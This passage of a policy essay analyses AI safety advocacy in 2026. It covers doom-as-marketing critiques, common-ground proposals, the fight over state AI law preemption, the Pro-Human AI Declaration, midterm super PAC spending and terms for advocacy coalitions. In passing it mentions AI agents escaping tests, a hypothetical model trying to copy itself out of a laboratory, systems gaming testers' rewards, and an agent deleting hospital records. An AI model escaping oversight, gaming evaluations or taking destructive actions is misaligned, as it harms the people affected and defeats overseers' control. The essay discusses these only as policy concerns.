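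Price is right that *Nature* had no grounds for dismissing the risk. But his principle doesn't settle how to divide a budget between preventing extinction and preventing wrongful arrests, and that question is closer to what worried the editors. He recommends working on both problems together, which is easier when both need the same regulator than when the people working on them compete for the same grant.

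### Is doom good marketing?

The second accusation is that warnings of doom advertise the product. Critics call this "criti-hype", a term from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. The *Nature* editors made the same accusation, writing that an image of all-powerful AI attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Some critics think AI companies promote fears of catastrophe on purpose. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender describes the warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the story of the apocalypse is a scheme to seize natural resources. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*,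 says that stories of rogue agents impress investors. The news site Zeteo published Marx's essay alongside one by Nate Soares arguing that the threat is real.

Other critics accept that the fear is sincere. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour writes that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or Evan Hubinger. (Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, not under 10% as KEYT reported.) In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio observes that a true warning can still help to sell shares, since people may assume that software capable of killing everyone can also handle their email.

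This version is more plausible because it needs no conspiracy. Marcus (2026) claims in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he adds that this talk may have helped convince the White House that language models were vital to national survival, which made officials eager to get hold of them. The story of OpenAI's founding gives him some support. But investors also had growing sales and better models to attract them, so he can't assume the warnings brought in the money.

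A good way to weigh the charge is to ask who gains from the rules that the warnings lead to:

- *Self-policing* suits the companies very well. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports Gebru's view that technology leaders exaggerate AI's power while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She was speaking two days after the White House accord, which gave her a good example.
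- *Licences* can help large companies by burdening smaller ones. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency, and critics were right to be suspicious.
- *A coordinated slowdown* could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. It would also delay the products that the leading companies' investors are paying for, so the benefit to them is uncertain.
- *Liability and compulsory audits* mostly cost the companies money. Safety groups backed SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.
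- *A ban on superintelligence* would cost the leaders most of all, because they have raised enormous sums to build it. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis didn't sign the statement calling for one.

So the accusation fits the remedies companies prefer much better than the ones most safety advocates want. Advocates can answer it by supporting rules the companies dislike and criticising weak ones, even when their friends work at the company concerned. They should also accept that a frightening speech with no proposal may do little except make AI sound powerful.

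Sceptics sometimes go further and treat the sales motive as proof that the danger is false. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) lists alarms that technology companies have raised and says that none has come to pass. His examples include Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, which are good reasons to distrust executives' predictions. But a company could profit from exaggerating a danger that is also real. By October 2026, AI agents had escaped from their tests and attacked other companies, so at least one of the alarms was no longer hypothetical.

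### Three proposals for common ground

*People can support the same policy for different reasons.* In a 2021 paper, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People can agree to protect an endangered species even if one values God's creation, another values the ecosystem and a third hopes to find a medicine. Stix and Maas suggested that researchers worried about present AI and those worried about future AI could cooperate in the same way on selected policies, such as protecting public debate from manipulation.

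This is the most practical of the three proposals, since nobody has to win the argument about superintelligence first. Its weakness is that the allies' different reasons matter again when circumstances change. Someone who wants to protect the endangered species only for its medicine may leave the coalition if the medicine doesn't work. Safety groups and unions can both support a strong audit law, but they may disagree if a legislator offers to drop the part about jobs.

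Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that present and long-term concerns are connected, because early choices about a technology limit later ones. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will have staff, legal powers and court rulings to build on when it has to inspect something more dangerous. This gives safety advocates a good reason to help enforce laws on bias. The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence within two years, because regulators rarely learn that fast.

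One way to find allies is to widen the idea of an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A superintelligence that suddenly overpowers humanity is a decisive risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. On this view, someone working on disinformation may already be working on existential risk.

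Kasirzadeh's account fits Marcus's fear of dystopia well. It could also help a scholar of surveillance and a safety advocate see why each finds the other's work important. But someone can accept it without believing that AI could escape human control. The remedies differ too, because a society can become more resilient to disinformation or blackouts without making a superintelligence any safer. Advocates who tell critics "we're all worried about existential risk" may later find that the two groups meant different things by it.

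### The hardest ally: someone who thinks AI is weak

Suppose a safety advocate wants to work with a critic who thinks that language models are overpriced text generators. Seymour gives a philosophical version of this view. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that the extinction argument mistakes a description of its behaviour for a real cause. An advocate could reply that a thermostat with no inner life can still overheat a house. The critic may not be convinced, but they can still agree on quite a lot:

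| Demand | Advocate's reason | Critic's reason | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | It makes companies careful before a failure becomes catastrophic | Companies should pay for faulty products | Yes |
| Disclosure | It exposes dangerous behaviour early | It exposes errors, exploited workers and false claims | Yes, if the law covers both |
| Independent testing | It may find dangerous abilities or hidden goals | It shows whether the product works | Mostly, though they will argue over what to test |
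| A pause until AI is reliable | It gives researchers time | It keeps bad products away from the public | For a while |
| An emergency halt to training | The next system might be uncontrollable | None | No |

People who disagree about how clever AI systems are can still support liability, because a court doesn't have to settle that question. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can sue whether the agent was scheming or malfunctioning. Liability can't deter extinction directly, because nobody would be left to sue. But it makes companies pay for smaller failures of the same kind, and insurers may start asking those companies how they test their models.

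Both sides could support disclosure for a similar reason, depending on how the law is written. A law that requires reports only on dangerous capabilities might look to Bender like free advertising. One that also covers errors, working conditions and energy use would give her side information it wants, and independent testers could check the company's boasts as well as its safety claims.

Suppose testers report that an unreleased model tried to copy itself out of a company's laboratory. The company will finish training a more capable version in three weeks, and two rivals are close behind. The advocate wants all three companies to stop training that day. Because the attempt did no harm, the critic sees only a frightening story that will probably raise the company's share price. She might support an investigation, but she won't ask a president to halt a whole industry because of what she thinks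 is a malfunctioning text generator.

She may also differ on treaties. Bender objected to Sanders's comparison with nuclear treaties because an AI treaty would have governments making promises about what private companies do. That objection is weaker than it sounds, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to control private companies and let inspectors into their plants. But answering it only shows that an AI treaty could work, and she would still need to believe there was something worth stopping before supporting one.

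Marcus is a partial exception. He thinks AI is unreliable and extinction very unlikely, yet he wants a pause now, so a critic doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to support one. He and a safety advocate could campaign together for months and then disagree about when the pause should end. Marcus would lift it once AI was reliable and trustworthy. The advocate fears a system that looks reliable in every test because it has learned what the testers reward, and would want the pause to continue until someone could distinguish such a system from a reliable one.

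## Agreeing the terms of a coalition

Groups that object to AI for different reasons usually do best in a loose alliance around a demand each would make anyway. A tighter alliance can plan and bargain, but its members have to trust each other's funding, behaviour and judgement, and AI's critics mostly don't yet. American groups tried every form of alliance in 2025 and 2026. The loosest alliance won the clearest victory, while an attempt to unite left and right in one organisation lasted about a month.

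### Four forms of coalition

| Form | What it costs | What it commits members to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate campaigns for the same vote | Some duplicated work, and nobody who can bargain for everyone | Nothing beyond their own position | The 2025 fight over state AI laws |
| Joint statement | Weeks of drafting, and whatever each group gives up in the wording | Defending the text, and appearing beside the other signers | The Pro-Human AI Declaration |
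| Shared event or protest | Money, staff time, and the risk of what someone else says on stage | Turning up, and answering questions about the other speakers | The Pro-Human Assembly |
| Standing organisation | Salaries, meetings and some independence | Decisions that a member might not have made alone | The Pro-Human AI Coalition; Humans First |

A group can use several forms of coalition at once. It might protest alongside one ally, sign a letter with another, and need the votes of a third that it never meets.

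### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law. The provision's opponents had little else in common. Child-safety groups wanted to keep laws on chatbots, musicians wanted to keep laws against AI copies of their voices, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their powers. AI safety groups hoped that states would regulate the most capable models, while Congress was not doing so.

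The ban's opponents mostly ran separate campaigns. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, accepted a five-year version of the ban with exceptions, then withdrew her support about a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Leicht gives much of the credit to the populist right around Steve Bannon, and thinks the protest group PauseAI contributed little by comparison.

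The vote count makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. The opponents still won, and they did not have to negotiate a common text because they all wanted the ban removed.

The idea returned that autumn, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, objected that states "must retain the right to regulate", according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. In December Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "neutered" the states. (This is Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, not the senator.) A president can make it expensive for a state to pass a law, but "neutered"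 goes too far because he can't repeal state laws by order.

An alliance of separate campaigns can oppose a bill together but struggles to negotiate a compromise. When the Trahan–Obernolte draft of 2026 offered federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for preemption, nobody could bargain on behalf of all the opponents, and many would have refused a deal anyway. Megan Garcia told Curi that parents like her "don't trade lives" and wouldn't accept a bad AI law to get a good law on children's online safety.

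### A long declaration and a short letter

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how a coalition wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration at several workshops and ratified it after gathering in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute announced it on 4 March 2026. Its 33 principles cover human control, concentrated power, childhood and family, personal liberty and companies' legal responsibility.

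*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has an unusually wide range of supporters, and 908 individuals and 313 organisations have now signed it. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual.

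One of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats almost exactly the conditional ban on superintelligence from the institute's October 2025 statement, so the drafters didn't weaken the ban to attract unions and churches. But signatories of the New Orleans version only "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so a senator can't tell from a signature whether the teachers' union would spend any money to support a ban.

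The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of America's largest union federation, attached its own statement. In it, the institute supported the spirit of the principles and listed eight policies it considered essential, including collective bargaining, copyright and a voice for workers in AI research. None of them was about superintelligence. Letting an ally attach its own statement is a small concession, and it shows the other members what that ally will work for.

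The day after the Pro-Human Assembly, twenty organisations tried a shorter text. Their letter to the Senate's leaders, which ARI (2026) published, told senators that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbies for AI safety laws.) It made three main requests:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
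- Independent evaluation of advanced models should be compulsory.
- Congress should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups signed the letter, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as an individual. The letter got far fewer signatures than the Declaration and didn't ask for a ban. But a Senate aide could turn its requests into a bill, and consumer and family groups had signed a warning about existential risk. For a group that wants a law soon, that is probably more useful than another hundred signatures on the Declaration.

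Groups concerned about existential risk should also support their partners' campaigns. In spring 2026 unions and their allies sent Congress a letter about protecting workers from employers' use of AI. The Future of Life Institute signed after they had delivered it, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Signing late is a small gesture, but it suggests that the institute wants to help unions as well as ask for their help.

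### Sanders and Bannon on one programme

The Pro-Human Assembly of 15 September required less agreement than a joint text, since each speaker could make a different argument. The programme included Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, the Republican Blackburn, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union pointed Curi to an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data but does not address loss of control.

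Eight days later Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

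The assembly deserves little credit for the bill, because Sanders had announced his plan six days before the event. Left and right shared a stage there, but both sponsors of the first bill afterwards were progressives. Bannon's presence might make it easier for a Republican to support a later bill, and organisers could check this by asking Republican offices what would persuade them.

### Two standing organisations

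The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations, a chief executive, a steering committee and five areas of work. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, which wants people to control their own data. The coalition plans to coordinate policy, work with countries other than the United States and China, and develop campaign messages. The Center for AI and Digital Policy is a member, although Merve Hickok, who works there, has complained that money from both camps is polarising the field.

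The coalition is mostly a set of plans so far, so there is little to judge it by. None of its five areas is a ban on superintelligence. One is to build AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and the coalition's members could easily disagree about "open". Many people who want to weaken the big companies favor AI models that anyone can download. Many who fear loss of control don't, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have copied it.

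Humans First shows how quickly a standing organisation can split. At its March meeting in a New York church hall, the conservative writer Joe Allen appeared with Jeremy Ornstein, known through the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later the group rebranded as conservative. "In theory, it was a great idea," its leader, Amy Kremer, said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), but she said the left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working. She told Transformer that activists need to trust the people they work with, and that her supporters and the left's would disagree about Trump. Allen, who had wanted to keep Humans First out of party politics, left the group.

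Kremer's group arguably achieved more after the split. In May more than 60 Trump allies signed a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release, Curi reported. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute was among the signers, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Many of them would probably not have signed alongside a left-wing faction of the same group. So campaigners who want support from both parties may do better with two organisations making similar demands than with one.

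### Candidates and the midterms

Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards, planned for this from the start. It works with three political funds, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. The rival fund, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has raised more than $140 million, much of it from the technology industry.

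The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores told The Nation (2026) that Leading the Future was spending $10 million to stop him. Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect* that Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC with money from progressive groups, spent $250,000 on its first advertisements, which attacked the AI billionaires opposing Bores. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

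Leicht thinks the $19 million spent supporting Bores, a charismatic candidate, achieved little beyond making him better known. He says Lasher was the favourite from the start, so the result doesn't show that the industry's money beat Bores. More worryingly, Leicht claims that other politicians learned from the fight to avoid the subject, and that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI.

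Both funds otherwise had strong records in the primaries. By CNBC's count, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records are weak evidence that either fund changed a result, because funds tend to back candidates who are already likely to win.

In October Guardrails Action, an advocacy group, threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to AI safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, a small sum beside $140 million. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,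 had withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers. That donation was about twenty times what Guardrails Alliance planned to spend.

The Democrats' victory in the midterms on 3 November doesn't show that voters chose AI safety. Leading the Future had backed candidates in both parties, and voters had many other things to be angry about. Two of Guardrails Alliance's targets were Republicans, whom a national swing to the Democrats would have hurt anyway. The third, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, faced a democratic socialist, so his race was a slightly better test of whether industry money hurts a candidate, but one race can't prove much. Comparing candidates who took the money with similar candidates who didn't, across dozens of districts, would be a better test.

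Data centres were the issue that reached most campaigns. By August, candidates in both parties were racing to distance themselves from data centres, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Newly elected members of Congress may therefore feel they owe voters something on the issue, but few will have promised anything about superintelligence.

### The case for a broad coalition

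The simplest argument for a broad coalition is that it can draw more people. Transformer points out that protests with carefully hedged demands, such as asking each chief executive to pause if all the others do, "can only rally so many people". Far more people have turned out against data centres. A protest that brings together worried parents, angry residents and people who fear extinction is also harder for a senator to dismiss as a niche interest.

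Cross-party support also matters in American law-making, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Even Leicht, who distrusts broad movements, thinks every politician must be able to explain to their own voters why AI safety is good. Any coalition that can get 60 votes will contain people its members dislike, and a forum post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, calls ideological discomfort "essential" to a broad effort.

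Finally, allies can work against a shared opponent without agreeing about superintelligence. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) brought together children's safety, disability rights and AI safety groups to ask Democrats to reject support from the super PAC Leading the Future.

Some on the left think the main purpose of a coalition is to oppose the big technology companies. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents the data centre protests as the kind of working-class coalition that socialists have dreamed of, a movement "against Big Tech billionaires". The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, similarly urges campaigners to make AI a fight about power instead of progress. This framing is useful because people understand it at once, and because the companies they are angry with are the ones trying to build superintelligence.

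If the left won, the government could take over the leading AI companies, share the profits and carry on with the same research. That might satisfy someone whose complaint was about billionaires, but the danger of losing control of AI would be the same. A safety group can join a campaign against corporate power, but it should ask early whether its allies would accept a publicly owned superintelligence.

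### Does extinction drop off the list?

Campaigners sometimes use the term "omnicause" for a movement that has absorbed every related grievance. Leicht predicted this drift and called the likely result an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

Later events partly support him. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders's call to halt AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data centre moratorium and declined to comment on the halt. Representative Ro Khanna backed pausing data centres in three states but didn't directly address a halt. The popular demand to pause data centres let both politicians sound tough without taking a position on the harder demand to halt AI, though they might have avoided taking one even without a data centre movement.

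The Declaration kept its clause on superintelligence, and the September letter named existential risk in its second paragraph. AI safety groups helped produce both. A group seems more likely to drop the subject of extinction when it follows whatever its newest members care about, as Humans First did when it turned to data centres. So a safety group should worry more about who controls the list of demands than about how many allies sign.

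### Alliances that depend on confusion

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described another danger in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. He had asked about thirty people what they meant by "consciousness" and got more than a dozen different answers. Most seemed surprised when he told them about the other answers. They could all agree that consciousness was valuable because each meant something different by it.

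Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. It grows because a word has many meanings, and its members tend to resist defining the word, since a clear definition would split them into factions. His interviews were informal and he reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence about consciousness. But the mechanism is plausible, and he suggested that "safety" might be another such word.

Members of a coalition may mean different things by "pro-human". A union may mean that people should keep their jobs, an archbishop that nobody should treat people as machines, and a safety advocate that people should stay alive. Even the meaning of "superintelligence" varies. The Declaration doesn't define the term. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say that products already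 on sale do this. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, signed the Declaration after announcing a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He says that people would stay in control of it, so he may see no contradiction, but other signers might.

In the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommended, allies knowingly support the same law for different reasons. Members of a conflationary alliance use the same word but want different laws, and may find out only when somebody drafts one. To tell which kind of alliance it has, a coalition can ask each member separately to describe something the coalition's demand would make illegal. If the answers don't match, it is better to find out before announcing the demand.

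### Party capture and other people's behaviour

A coalition can also become tied to one party. The April letter against Leading the Future attacked the fund's connections to Trump's administration, which suited an appeal to Democrats but made it nearly impossible for Trump's supporters to sign. Bores hoped his campaign would help "unite the Democratic Party against a common enemy". By October, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026), Casar was saying that progressives' effort to make the fund "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, was having an impact.

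Each of these steps was reasonable for a Democrat, but together they could lead Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Polls after Jacob Coxon's resignation already showed a wide gap between the parties. A group that needs 60 Senate votes should count how many Republicans could comfortably sign its next letter.

Allies' behaviour can be just as damaging. Kremer helped to organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she didn't take part in the attack. When her group joined a data centre protest in New Jersey, some progressives told the local organiser they were worried about what else the group stood for. Her involvement also gave the protest's opponents an easier subject than the data centre. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead Leading the Future's advocacy arm, told Transformer that nobody was better than Kremer at "storming buildings".

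Safety groups can embarrass their allies too. ARI ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over her draft bill, and according to Leicht, one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements focused on preemption and left out the bill's safety measures. A researcher who had joined the coalition to get those measures might reasonably have asked who approved the advertisements.

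### One demand and no position on anything else

MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants a very large coalition with a very narrow aim. *Keep the Coalition Large*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects taking a stand against AI art or robotic weapons to simplify the message. It argues that people who disagree about art, drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools can still work together to ban superintelligence. It says members should feel free to campaign on those issues but should not bundle them with human survival.

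The supplement compares such a coalition to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Each thought the other was a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a separate danger and cooperated enough to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The comparison supports working with enemies on one issue, but it also shows the limits of doing so, because the two governments already agreed that nuclear war would be a disaster, while many of AI's critics don't yet believe in superintelligence.

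A narrow coalition is the best arrangement for a group that wants an international halt. It keeps the demand intact and lets a socialist and a Trump supporter sign the same statement. But it offers little to a union that wants help with layoffs, and it has no rule for what to do when an ally behaves badly. It will probably need separate favours to hold it together, such as a safety group's experts testifying for a union's bill.

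### An invented example: four groups and six demands

Suppose an AI safety group, a teachers' union, a parents' group and residents fighting a data centre meet to choose a demand for their state legislature. Each group scores six possible demands from 0 to 3, where 0 means it would oppose the demand, 1 accept it, 2 support it and 3 campaign hard for it.

| Demand | Safety group | Union | Parents | Residents | Total |
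|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made text and pictures | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Liability for harm | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Compulsory incident reports | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| State support for an international halt to superintelligence | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| A moratorium on new data centres | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A union veto over AI in classrooms | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The union opposes the halt because its members haven't debated it. It also opposes the moratorium, because building workers in the same federation want the jobs. The parents oppose the veto because some of them like AI tutors. Nobody opposes labels, liability or incident reports, and labels have by far the most support.

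If a law on each passed and every company obeyed it perfectly, could a company still build a superintelligence that nobody can control?

- *Labels* wouldn't make any difference. The company could train the same system at the same speed, and label everything the system wrote. The law might even make things slightly worse if legislators decided they had dealt with AI for the year.
- *Liability* would help a little, by giving companies a reason to prevent smaller losses of control.
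- *Incident reports* could help more, depending on a few words. If the law covers only products on sale, the state will hear about bad chatbots. If it also covers models that companies haven't released, the state will hear when one tries to escape from a test. The reports lower the risk only if somebody then acts on them.

The most popular demand would therefore do nothing about extinction, and the most useful one could lose its value during drafting, because only the safety group cares much about unreleased models. If a legislator offered to drop the wording that covers those models, the other three groups might not mind.

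The safety group should probably propose a joint campaign for incident reports, with that demand written into the agreement. It could sign a letter supporting labels without spending money on them, and send an expert to testify for liability, which the parents want badly. It should campaign for the halt separately. If the others insist on labels alone, it can decline on friendly terms and spend its time on other work.

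### Terms to settle in advance

The four groups could fit their agreement on a single page:

> We want AI companies to report serious incidents to the state, including incidents with models they haven't released. We take no joint position on anything else. If a legislator offers a weaker version, any of us can stop the coalition from endorsing it. Only the two people named below speak for all of us. Each group will publish what it gives or lends to the campaign. None of us will threaten, encourage or excuse violence. Any group can leave at a day's notice and say why, and the rest will stop using its name.

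- *Demands.* Write down the words that nobody may trade away, and decide who judges a compromise. A veto for every member works with four groups. With fifty it would stop almost everything, so a larger coalition might require a two-thirds vote and let the losers say publicly that they disagree.
- *Spokespeople.* Choose them before a reporter calls. Everyone else can speak for their own group, including about extinction, and members shouldn't have to pretend that they share each other's fears.
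- *Money.* Publish loans as well as gifts. In the summer Humans First still owed money to the Center for AI Safety, and Kremer wouldn't tell Transformer how much, which helped people who wanted to call the group a front.
- *Conduct.* After the April attack on Sam Altman's home, a rule against violence needs no explanation. It is harder to agree on what members may do in their own name. A workable rule is that the coalition answers only for joint events and advertisements, and that two members must approve each advertisement.
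- *Leaving.* Decide who keeps the mailing list, the website and the unspent money. People who signed up about chatbots didn't necessarily agree to emails about data centres, so a departing group should take only the supporters who choose to go with it.

### Signs that a coalition is failing

Members can check for most of these every few months:

- Nobody can name an offer the coalition would refuse. It probably has a slogan instead of a demand.
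- The demand that brought a group in has moved from the first line of the leaflet to the last, and nobody remembers deciding that.
- The membership keeps growing, but no legislator or company has changed position. New logos are easier to collect than votes.
- Reporters ask mostly about the members' pasts or funders. One bad week is normal, but after two months of it the coalition is costing its members more attention than it brings them.
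- All the new members come from one party, and the few from the other have stopped attending.
- One group pays for nearly everything. The others may be afraid to disagree with it, and the coalition could collapse if it leaves.
- Members learn about the coalition's decisions from the news. Someone is already bargaining in their name, and they should find out what that person has offered.
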